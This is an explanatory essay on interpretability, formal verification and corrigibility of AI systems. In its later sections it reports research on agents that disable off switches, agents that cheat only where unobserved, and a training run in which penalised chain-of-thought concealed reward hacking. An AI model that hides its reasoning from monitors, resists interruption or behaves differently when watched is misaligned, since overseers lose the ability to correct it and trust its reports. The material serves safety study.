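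*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein et al., 2021) reports experiments with 3,800 people that tested how well they could predict a model's output and correct its mistakes. The models made the same predictions but differed in how many features they used and whether participants could see their workings. Participants who saw the workings of a model with few features were better at predicting its output. However, participants who saw a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

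That is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that a nurse or a loan officer will catch a readable model's errors during a working day. It is weaker evidence about audits, in which an expert has time to study the model before anyone uses it. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. This was accurate for the hospital's records, because patients with asthma had received more aggressive treatment. If doctors had used the model to decide whom to treat first, those patients would have received less care. A doctor can find the asthma rule in a readable model, but only someone who knows how hospitals treat asthma will see what is wrong with it.

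### Training a transformer that people can read

Anyone with the weights of a transformer can check its arithmetic, but the parts mean little on their own. A neuron may be active for several unrelated concepts, and a concept may be spread over many neurons. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out the algorithms inside a trained network despite this.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make models easier to read by changing how they are trained. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, which made it harder for training to spread a concept over many neurons.

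The researchers trained the models on Python code and chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average activity. They call this part a *circuit*. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code about equally well, as measured by pretraining loss.

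The quotation-mark circuit has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. Early in the network, one neuron detects a quotation mark of either type, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later component uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text. Gao and colleagues also found that freezing everything outside a circuit did little harm to performance on its task, but removing the circuit badly damaged it.

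Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a bracket signal over all the text so far instead of counting the open brackets, and the model closes with two if the average is high enough. Two open brackets among 10 symbols give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one among 10. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. The same kind of input also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence for transparency as a safety trait than a tidy diagram would be, because reading the model let people predict an error and then confirm it.

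Sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Setting more weights to zero while keeping the total number fixed made the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Enlarging the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the model more capable, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect to train frontier models this way, and hope instead to reach roughly the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020.

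Interpreting each of the three circuits by hand also took a researcher about a day. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, automated the interpretation and applied it to single weights, without choosing a task first. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. One such rule might be that the weight matters after verbs of speaking such as "called" or "shouted".

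To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it did not. Suppose that removing the weight everywhere raises the model's error by 10 units. If restoring it where the rule applies leaves an increase of 2, that recovers 80% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else leaves an increase of 9, that recovers 10%. The rule's score is the lower of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, so it scores 0.8 and passes their threshold of 0.75. They rejected any rule that applied to more than half of the text.

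| Model | Weights that passed on the text used to write the rule | Weights that passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. Between them, sparse training raised the share of weights with a reliable short description about sixfold. Nearly all of the plausible rules for Pythia-70m failed on new text, which is a warning for interpretability research in general. Even in the best sparse model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable short description, and a rule for when a weight matters does not fully explain what the weight does.

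All the models in the table are transformers, yet people can read much more of some than of others. Much of the opacity that people attribute to the transformer architecture therefore comes from ordinary training, which doesn't optimize for readability. However, the drawbacks of sparse training suggest that developers will need more than the desire for readable models to remove this opacity.

### Reading what a model writes about its own reasoning

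Many language models now write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. This text is far easier to read than the weights, and developers use other models to search it for signs of cheating. The text is useful only as long as it reflects what the model does, and training can make it less accurate.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any product, and the figures come from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Terms associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, so someone who read only the reasoning would have thought that the model was improving. Meanwhile, signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks not mentioned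 in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs of hacking in the solutions track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned in the reasoning grew from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause, though two small runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

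Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes these results and adds that models differ in how well they can control their written reasoning, for example by leaving out a topic when told to. Cheng reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any current model, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the test didn't exist yet. The better a model can keep a topic out of its reasoning, the less a monitor learns from not finding it there.

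A change of architecture could remove the written reasoning that people read. A language model normally has to turn each step into words and read them back, but engineers can design a model that passes lists of numbers from step to step instead. Such a model might reason just as well, or better, since a list of numbers can carry more detail than a word. People would then have to rely on methods for studying the network's internals.

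### Methods built for one architecture

Those methods may not work equally well on every network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, reports that researchers have developed and tested most of them on transformers that generate text one word at a time. The study of circuits began with convolutional networks, which process images, but the details of finding a circuit depend heavily on a transformer's components.

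Mamba and RWKV are language models that keep a running summary of the text and update it as they read, instead of connecting positions directly as a standard transformer does. To interpret them, researchers have to work out how the summary stores information and how to trace a cause through thousands of updates. Diffusion language models pose a different problem. Many experiments on transformers measure how a change inside the network affects the next word, but a diffusion model has no single next word to measure because it fills in several positions at once and revises them over many rounds.

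Even a common variation on the transformer, the *mixture-of-experts* model, is harder to read. A router sends each piece of text through a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. Researchers often test a mechanism by altering a signal and watching what changes later in the model. In these models the alteration may also send the text to different experts, so it is hard to separate the signal's own effect from the effect of the new route. A model that uses two of eight experts in each of 30 layers also has more than 10^43 possible routes.

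Some methods for reading transformers have carried over to other architectures with varying success, including editing a fact stored in a network and steering its output by adding a signal to its internal activity. Barez and colleagues take this as an early sign that some findings hold for neural networks in general. If they do, the work on reading transformers will not be wasted when developers move to another architecture.

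Another difficulty, which would remain in any architecture, is that many methods train a more readable substitute to reproduce the original network's internal activity, instead of examining that network directly. Gao and colleagues also tried this by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with translations between the two at each layer. When they altered the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change over, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one simple behaviour in a small network.

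Barez and colleagues warn that two networks can give the same outputs by different internal methods, so a substitute may have mechanisms that the original lacks, or miss some that it has. This matters most when researchers search the substitute for something dangerous, such as a mechanism for deception, and don't find it, because the original may still have one.

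## Verification: what can be proved about each kind of model

Someone who reads a network, or a readable substitute for it, can easily miss the one input that causes an accident. A proof covers every input in a stated range, so it doesn't depend on anyone noticing that input. Each paradigm includes some models that a computer can check in a second and others that are too hard for any known method, although people often assume that such proofs are possible for symbolic models and impossible for neural networks.

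### Decision trees, alone and in groups

Suppose a hospital uses a decision tree to set the rate of a painkiller pump, and the pharmacists want proof that no patient under 40 kg gets more than 5 ml an hour. Each leaf of the tree has a rate and a list of conditions that lead to it, such as "weight under 55 kg and kidney function below 60". A program goes through the leaves, skips those that no patient under 40 kg can reach, and checks the rate at the rest. If the example leaf has a rate of 6 ml an hour, a 38 kg patient with kidney function below 60 is a counterexample. If no leaf fails, the property holds for every possible patient. A tree of depth 10 has at most 1,024 leaves, so the check takes a fraction of a second.

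Checking leaf by leaf doesn't work for ensembles such as XGBoost, where the rate might be the sum of the outputs of 100 trees. A patient reaches one leaf in each tree, so the program has to consider combinations of leaves. Kantchelian and colleagues proved in 2016 that this problem is NP-complete.

Proving limits on the combined output of many decision trees can be hard, as a logic puzzle called 3-SAT shows. The task is to find values that meet a list of conditions, each with three alternatives, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". A small tree can check each condition, outputting 1 if the values meet it and 0 if they don't. For a puzzle with 50 conditions, the outputs can add up to 50 only if the puzzle has a solution. A program that could quickly prove that the total never reaches 50, whenever that is true, could also quickly recognise every unsolvable puzzle, and nobody knows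 how to do that.

### Logic programs

The earlier proof of the robot's sign rule worked by adding the negated property and looking for a contradiction. Whether such a search ends depends on what the rules may contain. Datalog bans function symbols, which build new objects out of old ones, as in `room_after(X)`. If the records name 300 rooms, a Datalog program can deal only with those 300. A clause with one variable then has 300 cases to check, and a clause with three has 27 million.

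A proof about every possible hospital can't rely on a known list of rooms. The search for such a proof still always finishes if the statement is in the Bernays–Schönfinkel fragment of logic, which bans function symbols and restricts how a statement may combine "for every" with "there is". If a property in this fragment has a counterexample, it has one with no more objects than the statement introduces. For the robot's sign rule, it is enough to check hospitals with a single room. However, the worst-case time is doubly exponential. A function of that kind, 2^(2^n), is 256 for n = 3 and about 10^19 for n = 6.

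In full first-order logic, a search will eventually find a proof if there is one, but it may run forever if there isn't. Because Prolog is Turing-complete, no method can decide every property of every Prolog program.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network represents uncertain facts as nodes, with an arrow from each fact to those that depend directly on it. A proof about such a model usually has to bound a probability for every combination of evidence.

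Suppose the hospital puts a pressure mat in each bed to support the robot's motion sensor, and wants proof that the robot waits whenever the mat fires. The mat fires in 80% of occupied rooms and 5% of empty ones. As before, 30% of rooms are occupied, and the motion sensor is silent in 10% of occupied rooms and 90% of empty ones. The less alarming of the two cases is a silent motion sensor:

P(occupied | mat fires, motion silent) = (0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 0.43

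The robot enters only when this chance is below about 4.8%, so the property holds. With 20 more sensors there would be over a million combinations of readings, but one calculation would still be enough to check the property if each sensor's reading depended only on whether somebody is in the room. Each reading would then multiply the odds that somebody is there by its own factor, so the worst case is when every sensor gives the reading with the smallest factor.

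This shortcut doesn't work when many facts influence one another, and even a single probability can then be hard to compute. For example, if fair coin tosses set each of the 30 letters in a 3-SAT puzzle to true or false, the probability of meeting all the conditions is the number of solutions divided by 2^30, so computing it exactly requires counting the solutions. If the facts form a simple chain, a computer can eliminate them one at a time, and 30 yes-or-no facts take only about a hundred multiplications. Between these extremes, the computing time grows exponentially with the number of facts that the computer has to consider together.

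### Neural networks

Many neural networks consist of *ReLU units*, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If it is known which units pass their input on, the network reduces to a linear formula, which a computer can check quickly. But each unit can either pass its input on or output zero, so 300 units have up to 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of these networks is NP-complete.

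Modern verifiers avoid most of the combinations by working with ranges. Take a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and two units:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose the property is that y never exceeds 1.5. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so a first estimate allows y to reach 2, which is too loose to prove the property. The verifier then splits the range of x. If x is positive, h₂ is 0, and if x is negative, h₁ is 0. In both cases y is at most 1, which proves the property. In a large network, the verifier needs estimates tight enough to settle most units without a split.

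An annual competition measures how far these methods reach, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the latest results. The main track had 3,373 properties to prove or refute. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, which its developers wrote with Anthropic's Claude in two months, settled 3,108. The networks varied greatly in size:

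| Network | Task | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | advising aircraft how to avoid collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| Two vision transformers | classifying small photos | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| TinyImageNet network | classifying photos | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| VGG16 | classifying large photos | 138 million | 150,528 |

Parameter counts can be misleading, because the range of inputs a proof covers matters as much. Each VGG16 property concerns changes to one photo, and some allow only a single pixel to change. The 94% also depends on which problems people submit. For the vision transformers, for example, the proposers left out photos for which a simple method had found a proof or an attack had succeeded. Still, progress has been rapid. When researchers first checked the ACAS Xu networks, one property could take days and some runs never finished, whereas the competition now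 allows 116 seconds.

The verifiers themselves make mistakes. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even the winner gave one. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, whereas real networks use rounded numbers, so a property proved with a very thin margin may not hold when the network runs.

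Training can make a network easier to verify. One network in the competition, trained with a method that favours provable robustness, classified 83.5% of a standard set of small photos correctly. For 66.0% of the photos, α,β-CROWN also proved that no change of up to 2 brightness steps out of 255 per pixel could make the answer wrong. For a network trained to withstand 8 steps, the figures were only 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of these photos correctly, so networks trained for provable robustness are much less accurate. A wider version of the first network was slightly more accurate, at 85.4%, but α,β-CROWN proved robustness for only 60.3% of photos, partly because twice as many checks ran out of time.

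For a deep reinforcement learning agent, a proof about one decision is rarely enough. Each action changes the agent's next input, so the proof also needs a model of the environment. In some of the competition's control problems, researchers build the equations of motion into the network and check whether a machine that starts in a safe state will always stay in one. These problems have only two to six state variables.

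### Transformers

Transformers are harder to verify than simpler networks because of attention, the step in which each position draws on the others. Attention scores every position, and a function called *softmax* turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, so changing one score changes every share. Verifiers usually replace softmax with a simpler approximation, which may be too loose for a proof.

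*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves part of this problem exactly. Given the range of each score, there is always a worst case with every score at one end of its range. For 16 positions that leaves 65,536 combinations, and the paper proves that only 17 need checking. On a small attention model that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the method raised the share of images with a proof from 20.3% to 77.8%. With all ten digits and the same amount of change to the images, the share was only 1.2%.

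Language models are far larger, and Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, report that verifiers can't yet handle a whole one. They therefore checked one layer at a time to see how closely a readable substitute matches the layer it stands for when someone replaces words with synonyms. For one layer of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, special training reduced the provable gap between substitute and layer by about 90%. But only two or three of the substitute's 20 most active features provably stayed in the top 20. Someone who relies on those features to spot a dangerous request might therefore miss a paraphrase of it.

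Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed GPT-2 from end to end in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, but only for tiny changes to the numbers that represent each word. These changes were at most about 7% of the distance to the nearest other word, so the certified range contains no sentence except the original. The results also rely on an error estimate that was calculated from samples and doubled for safety, so they are not fully proved. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces one GPT-2 mechanism for handling quotation marks with a short program. Its proofs cover 1,280 fixed prompts and apply to the altered model, not to GPT-2 itself.

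### Writing down what to prove

In every paradigm, a proof covers only the property somebody wrote down. One of the competition's benchmarks concerns chatbots that must say they are machines when a user asks. For each known way of asking, the designers generated paraphrases, turned each one into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The verifier tries to prove that a small network classifies every point in the box as the same question. A user may phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the larger network that turns sentences into numbers.

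A proof can also rest on a false assumption about the world, for example that the camera never misses a sign or that nobody has unplugged the pressure mat.

The hospital would like to prove that the robot causes no harm, but there is no agreed formal statement of that goal. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, found no single definition of safety among the participants. Some took safety to mean that a machine stays within certain physical limits, others that it withstands attacks, and others that people can understand what it will do. They agreed that harm depends on context.

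### Can anyone verify an agent?

*Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) concludes that the safety of AI agents cannot be proved. It describes an agent as a language model that repeatedly has a computer run programs, and counts the agent as unsafe if it ever runs one that behaves like a dangerous program. An agent could run a harmless program p and then, only if p finishes, run a dangerous one. An algorithm that could always determine whether such an agent is unsafe could also determine whether p ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

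The argument assumes that p may run for ever, whereas real agents have limited time and memory. Franco and Gershenson show that safety is decidable under such limits, as long as one can also decide which programs are dangerous. The cost can still be enormous. If an agent remembers L items, each a whole number from 0 to B, a verifier that can only observe the agent's choices may need

(B + 1)^L + L − 1

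observations. For 100 items that are each 0 or 1, this is about 10^30. Access to the agent's code doesn't remove the difficulty in the worst case, where the problem is PSPACE-complete, a class that researchers believe to be harder still than NP-complete.

The impossibility result also concerns a method that must give the right answer about every possible agent. An engineer has to verify only one agent, and can design it to be easy to verify. A method that never approves an unsafe agent is still possible if the engineer accepts that it will fail to approve some safe ones. A hospital robot with four fixed commands (move, wait, open the door, call a nurse) can't run arbitrary programs, so the argument doesn't apply to it. The argument does apply to an agent whose approved tools include a Python interpreter, because the agent can use the interpreter to run any program.

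Franco and Gershenson also prove that two agents can be safe alone and unsafe together. In their example, one agent only sends a number, and the other runs a dangerous program if it receives that number. An engineer could catch this by checking how the second agent responds to every possible message. But checking each agent separately would not help if each one ran a harmless part of a dangerous computation.

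Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, is more optimistic about proof. The paper considers an AI system that keeps proposing changes to itself and a gate that accepts or rejects each one. If the gate is a classifier, and safe and unsafe changes overlap in the features it uses, lowering the risk of accepting a bad change means rejecting more good ones. Suppose the system proposes a million changes, the chances of accepting a bad one, added up over all the proposals, must not exceed 1, and safe and unsafe changes differ by one standard deviation. Even if every proposal were good, the best classifier would accept only about 87, while a gate that could prove half of them safe would accept 500,000.

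Such a gate needs a limit on how much a change in the parameters can alter behaviour. For example, if a robot stays at least 50 cm from every obstacle, and changing its parameters by one unit shifts its path by at most 10 metres, any change smaller than 0.05 units is safe. This works only where people can express safety as a margin and calculate the limit. On GPT-2, Scrivens had to estimate the limit when 147,456 parameters could change, and obtained an unconditional guarantee only when 17,408 or fewer could change.

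### What testing can establish

Behavioural testing needs no formal specification, only someone who can recognise a failure. It can also cover the whole system, including the camera, the rounding errors and the loose plug on the pressure mat. If the robot makes 3,000 randomly chosen trips without a failure, the hospital can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1 trip in 1,000. A robot that failed at that rate would complete all 3,000 trips without a failure only about 5% of the time (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05).

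That conclusion holds only while future trips resemble those in the test. Random testing is also a poor way to rule out rare failures that somebody could trigger on purpose. The verification competition includes networks with planted counterexamples that standard attacks struggle to find, and a proof would have to account for those too.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, accept that testing can show that a model has a capability, and that it is often adequate for specific claims about bias or robustness. But they argue that testing can't show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during testing produces the same test results as a model without one. The laws and guidelines they reviewed increasingly call for evidence that rules out problems like this.

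Proof can't supply that evidence yet either, because researchers lack both a formal definition of a hidden objective and a verifier that can handle an entire frontier model. Seth and Sankarapu propose giving outside evaluators access to a model's internal activity so they can look for signs of deception that its answers don't reveal. The two researchers don't think current methods for interpreting networks are mature enough to settle the question on their own.

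## Corrigibility: does the learning rule decide whether a system accepts correction?

A hidden objective would be less dangerous if operators could always switch a system off or change it. They can do this with a decision tree or a set of rules, because neither has goals that would lead it to resist being replaced. The same is true of a predictor without goals. For such models, corrigibility depends on how precisely people can edit them.

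The hospital robot's tree lets it into an occupied room if there is no sign and a delivery is due. If staff decide that a delivery is no reason to disturb anyone, the engineer changes that leaf from "enter" to "stay out", which changes the answer for exactly one of the eight possible inputs. In a tree with a million leaves, the same correction might involve thousands of them, but the engineer can add one check at the top that keeps the robot out if somebody is inside and otherwise uses the old tree. The same check works equally well in front of a neural network, as long as some input records whether somebody is inside. If the network's only input is a camera image, the engineer has to retrain it, with much less control over what else changes.

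Corrigibility is harder to maintain in an agent that keeps learning while people correct it, because the agent may learn from each correction how to avoid the next one.

### Learning to avoid the stop button

Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. The average reward for carrying boxes falls to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners care more about the boxes outside.

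They treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour instead of an event in its environment. In state s, an interruptible agent takes action a with probability

θ I(s) π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a | s)

Here π is the agent's own policy (its rule for choosing actions), and π_INT is the policy the operator imposes, such as "stop moving". I(s) is the chance that an interruption is triggered in situation s, and θ is the chance that a triggered interruption takes effect. θ starts below 1, so the agent can explore enough to learn its task, then rises towards 1. The agent is *safely interruptible* if, for every choice of I and π_INT, some such schedule for θ lets π become as good as the best policy for a world without interruptions. The agent must therefore learn to act as if nobody will interrupt it again, so it neither seeks nor avoids interruptions.

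Whether a learner meets this definition can depend on a single term in its update rule. Q-learning and Sarsa both keep a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate the total future reward from taking action a in state s. Suppose the action earns reward r and leads to state s′. The two methods then update the table as follows:

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)]

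The learning rate α sets how far each experience moves the estimate, and γ discounts later rewards. Q-learning uses the value of the best action a′ available in s′, while Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent actually takes there, even if someone forced the agent to take it.

Suppose the hospital robot can reach a ward through a short corridor or by a detour. Once it is in the corridor, carrying on is worth 10, but half the time a nurse presses a button that sends the robot back to its charger, which ends the trip and is worth 0. The detour is worth 7, entering the corridor gives no immediate reward, and γ is 0.9. Q-learning values entering the corridor at 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the best action there is to carry on. Sarsa values it at 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0) = 4.5. The Sarsa robot learns to take the detour, where no nurse can stop it, while the Q-learning robot keeps using the corridor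 however often nurses send it back.

Sarsa needs only a small fix. After an interruption, the update can use the action the agent would otherwise have chosen, which brings the value back to 9.

The proofs for both methods assume a small world in which the agent repeatedly tries every action in every state. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker version for an idealised agent in any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. They leave open whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly. This gap matters because developers mostly use these methods to train language models by reinforcement learning.

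Operators sometimes want a system to plan for interruptions rather than ignore them. If a hospital switches its robot off for maintenance at 2 a.m. every night, the robot should not set out with a patient's medicine at 1:59.

### The off-switch gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turns the problem into a small game on a grid. The agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. The direct route takes 8 steps and passes through a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds the agent until the game ends after 100 steps. A button disables the interruption, but reaching the goal by way of the button takes 12 steps.

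An agent that takes the direct route scores 50 − 8 = 42 if it isn't interrupted and −100 if it is, which averages −29. An agent that presses the button always scores 50 − 12 = 38, which is 67 points more than the direct route's average. The designers also keep a hidden score that counts only the games without an interruption, and on that score the direct route beats pressing the button by 42 to 38.

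Leike and colleagues trained two deep RL agents for a million steps each. A2C, which makes its recent actions more or less likely depending on how well they turned out, learned to press the button. As the theory predicts, Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, did not.

Rainbow's result also depended on how the program recorded interruptions. When the agent chose "left" and the interruption changed this to "up", which only bumped it into a wall, the program had to record "up" as the action taken. If it had recorded "left", the data would have shown that going left often fails in that cell, which could have led even Q-learning to avoid it. Leike and colleagues had to change their code to get this right. The result therefore depends on both the learning rule and how engineers log interruptions, so a hospital's "safely interruptible" robot could lose that property if its logging software changed.

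### Does it matter whose actions the agent learns from?

Sarsa and A2C are *on-policy* methods, which learn the value of the policy they are following. Q-learning is *off-policy*, because it can learn the value of one policy while following another. Leike and colleagues attributed their result to this difference. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that this explanation fails. They tested two on-policy versions of Sarsa. "Virtual" Sarsa updates with the action its own policy would choose, as in the repair above, while "empirical" Sarsa uses the action actually taken. They also tested evolution strategies, which try out many variants of a policy and favour those with the highest total reward.

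| Method | Type | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | off-policy | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | on-policy | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | on-policy | yes | no |
| Evolution strategies | on-policy | yes | no |

The objective that a method satisfies in the long run predicts its behaviour. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa find the best policy for a world where every chosen action is carried out, so they ignore anything that overrides their choices.

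The last column shows the drawback. In that game, drinking a flask of whisky earns the agent a few points but makes most of its later actions random. An agent that ignores a supervisor's override also ignores this loss of control. Engineers could get the right behaviour in both games only by deciding for each one whether the program records the action the agent chose or the one it carried out.

Another of their experiments tests deception. An agent can do a task in simulation or in reality, and a flaw in the reward function gives it more reward for cheating than for finishing the task honestly. If it chooses reality, a supervisor first checks what it would do in simulation and aborts the run if it would cheat there. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa tried to cheat everywhere and were always caught. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation, where nobody checks, and cheated there. Evolution strategies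 learned to behave honestly in simulation and cheat in reality, which earned the most reward. Each method produced the same result in all 100 of its training runs. Langlois and Everitt prefer the agents that earned less, because the supervisor can tell from their failures that the reward is faulty.

### Language models on the same grid

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, had four language models play the off-switch game on a grid of text characters, without explaining the goal, the rewards or the button. They ended each game after 50 steps.

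| Model | Hidden safety score | Reward received |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 41.3 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 30.4 | −8.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | −17.8 | −33.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −45.9 | −46.6 |

The first row is weak evidence that the model accepts interruption, even though its reward is close to the −4 expected from taking the direct route every time. When Çağatan and Zhao read the model's reasoning, they found that it mistook the interruption cell for an item to collect, walked into it, and concluded after the shutdown that the item "must have been picked up". The low scores are equally weak evidence of resistance. An agent that wanders for 50 steps scores −50, so GPT-4.1-mini can rarely have reached the goal.

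In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) told models how the grid works but not what counts as safe. With ordinary prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the 12-step route past the button and scored 38. Gallego then let it play three rounds of three games, with a bare warning after each unsafe step. After each round, the model rewrote its own instructions. By the last round, it took the 8-step route and scored 42 in all three repetitions. Gemini 3 Flash seldom pressed the button under any prompt, and its scores ranged from 0 to 42 with the warnings and from 0 to 28 without them.

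Claude's weights never changed, so the whole improvement came from the prompt. Claude wrote the rule "avoid cell B: it is a dangerous hazard. Cell I is safe". This produces the right behaviour for a poor reason, since the button is harmless to step on and matters only because it disables an operator's control. The rule would not stop the model from disabling a switch that looked different.

### Deferring because the human may know better

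A different approach is to give an agent a reason to want its off switch. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. Acting has value U, which the person knows and the robot does not. Switching off is worth 0. A rational person allows the action only when U is positive, so the three options are worth

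- acting: E[U]
- switching off: 0
- waiting: E[max(U, 0)]

Waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose the hospital robot estimates a 70% chance that a delivery is worth +10 to the patient and a 30% chance that it is worth −15 because the patient needs sleep. Acting has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5. Waiting has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the nurse will stop the delivery in the bad case.

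Nurses make mistakes, though. If the nurse decides wrongly with probability q, waiting is worth 7 − 11.5q, so the robot should still wait as long as q is below 39%. The more confident the robot is, the more reliable the nurse must be to justify waiting. If the robot assigns 99% probability to the good case, it should defer only to a nurse who is wrong less than 1.5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't always regard this as a flaw. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch.

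*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) uses a similar result to advise engineers against models that don't account for uncertainty. In its model, a robot that is certain of people's preferences will disable its switch if those people are only partly rational. This is the closest thing to an argument that Bayesian methods are inherently corrigible, but uncertainty is necessary, not sufficient, for deference in that model. *The Veto Variable* (2026) repeats a caveat from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that a robot able to learn what people want in some other way may prefer to disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

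### When the robot's model of people is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) raises a more serious objection. People need an off switch most when the designers have made a mistake, and that same mistake can also remove the robot's reason to defer.

In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is either 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth 2 or −50. The person knows θ, while the robot starts out giving both values equal probability. In one robot in ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, so the robot computes the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54. Both are higher than the safe action's value of 1. The robot is still uncertain about θ, but neither information about θ nor an order to shut down can change its decision. A robot is faulty and θ is 1 in 5% of cases, and the resulting −50 lowers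 the average by 2.5. The other 95% of cases can add at most 1.9, since no outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the person does.

A simple override works better. If engineers program the robot to obey every shutdown order regardless of its calculations, the person can ask for the safe action and then order a shutdown. A working robot follows the first instruction and earns 1, while a faulty one ignores it but obeys the second and earns 0, so the average is 0.9.

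This protection disappears if the faulty robot can act without passing through any state where the person can give the order. Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't help, because a large reward makes working robots shut down too. Setting the reward equal to whatever the robot expects to gain by carrying on makes it indifferent between the two, so even the smallest benefit from avoiding the button, such as reusing the button's parts, is enough to make the robot avoid it.

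Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on one small module that engineers can verify, rather than on all of the robot's beliefs about people being correct. Bayesian reasoning can't provide this safeguard by itself, because it corrects only the errors that the prior allows for.

### Ranking obedience above the task

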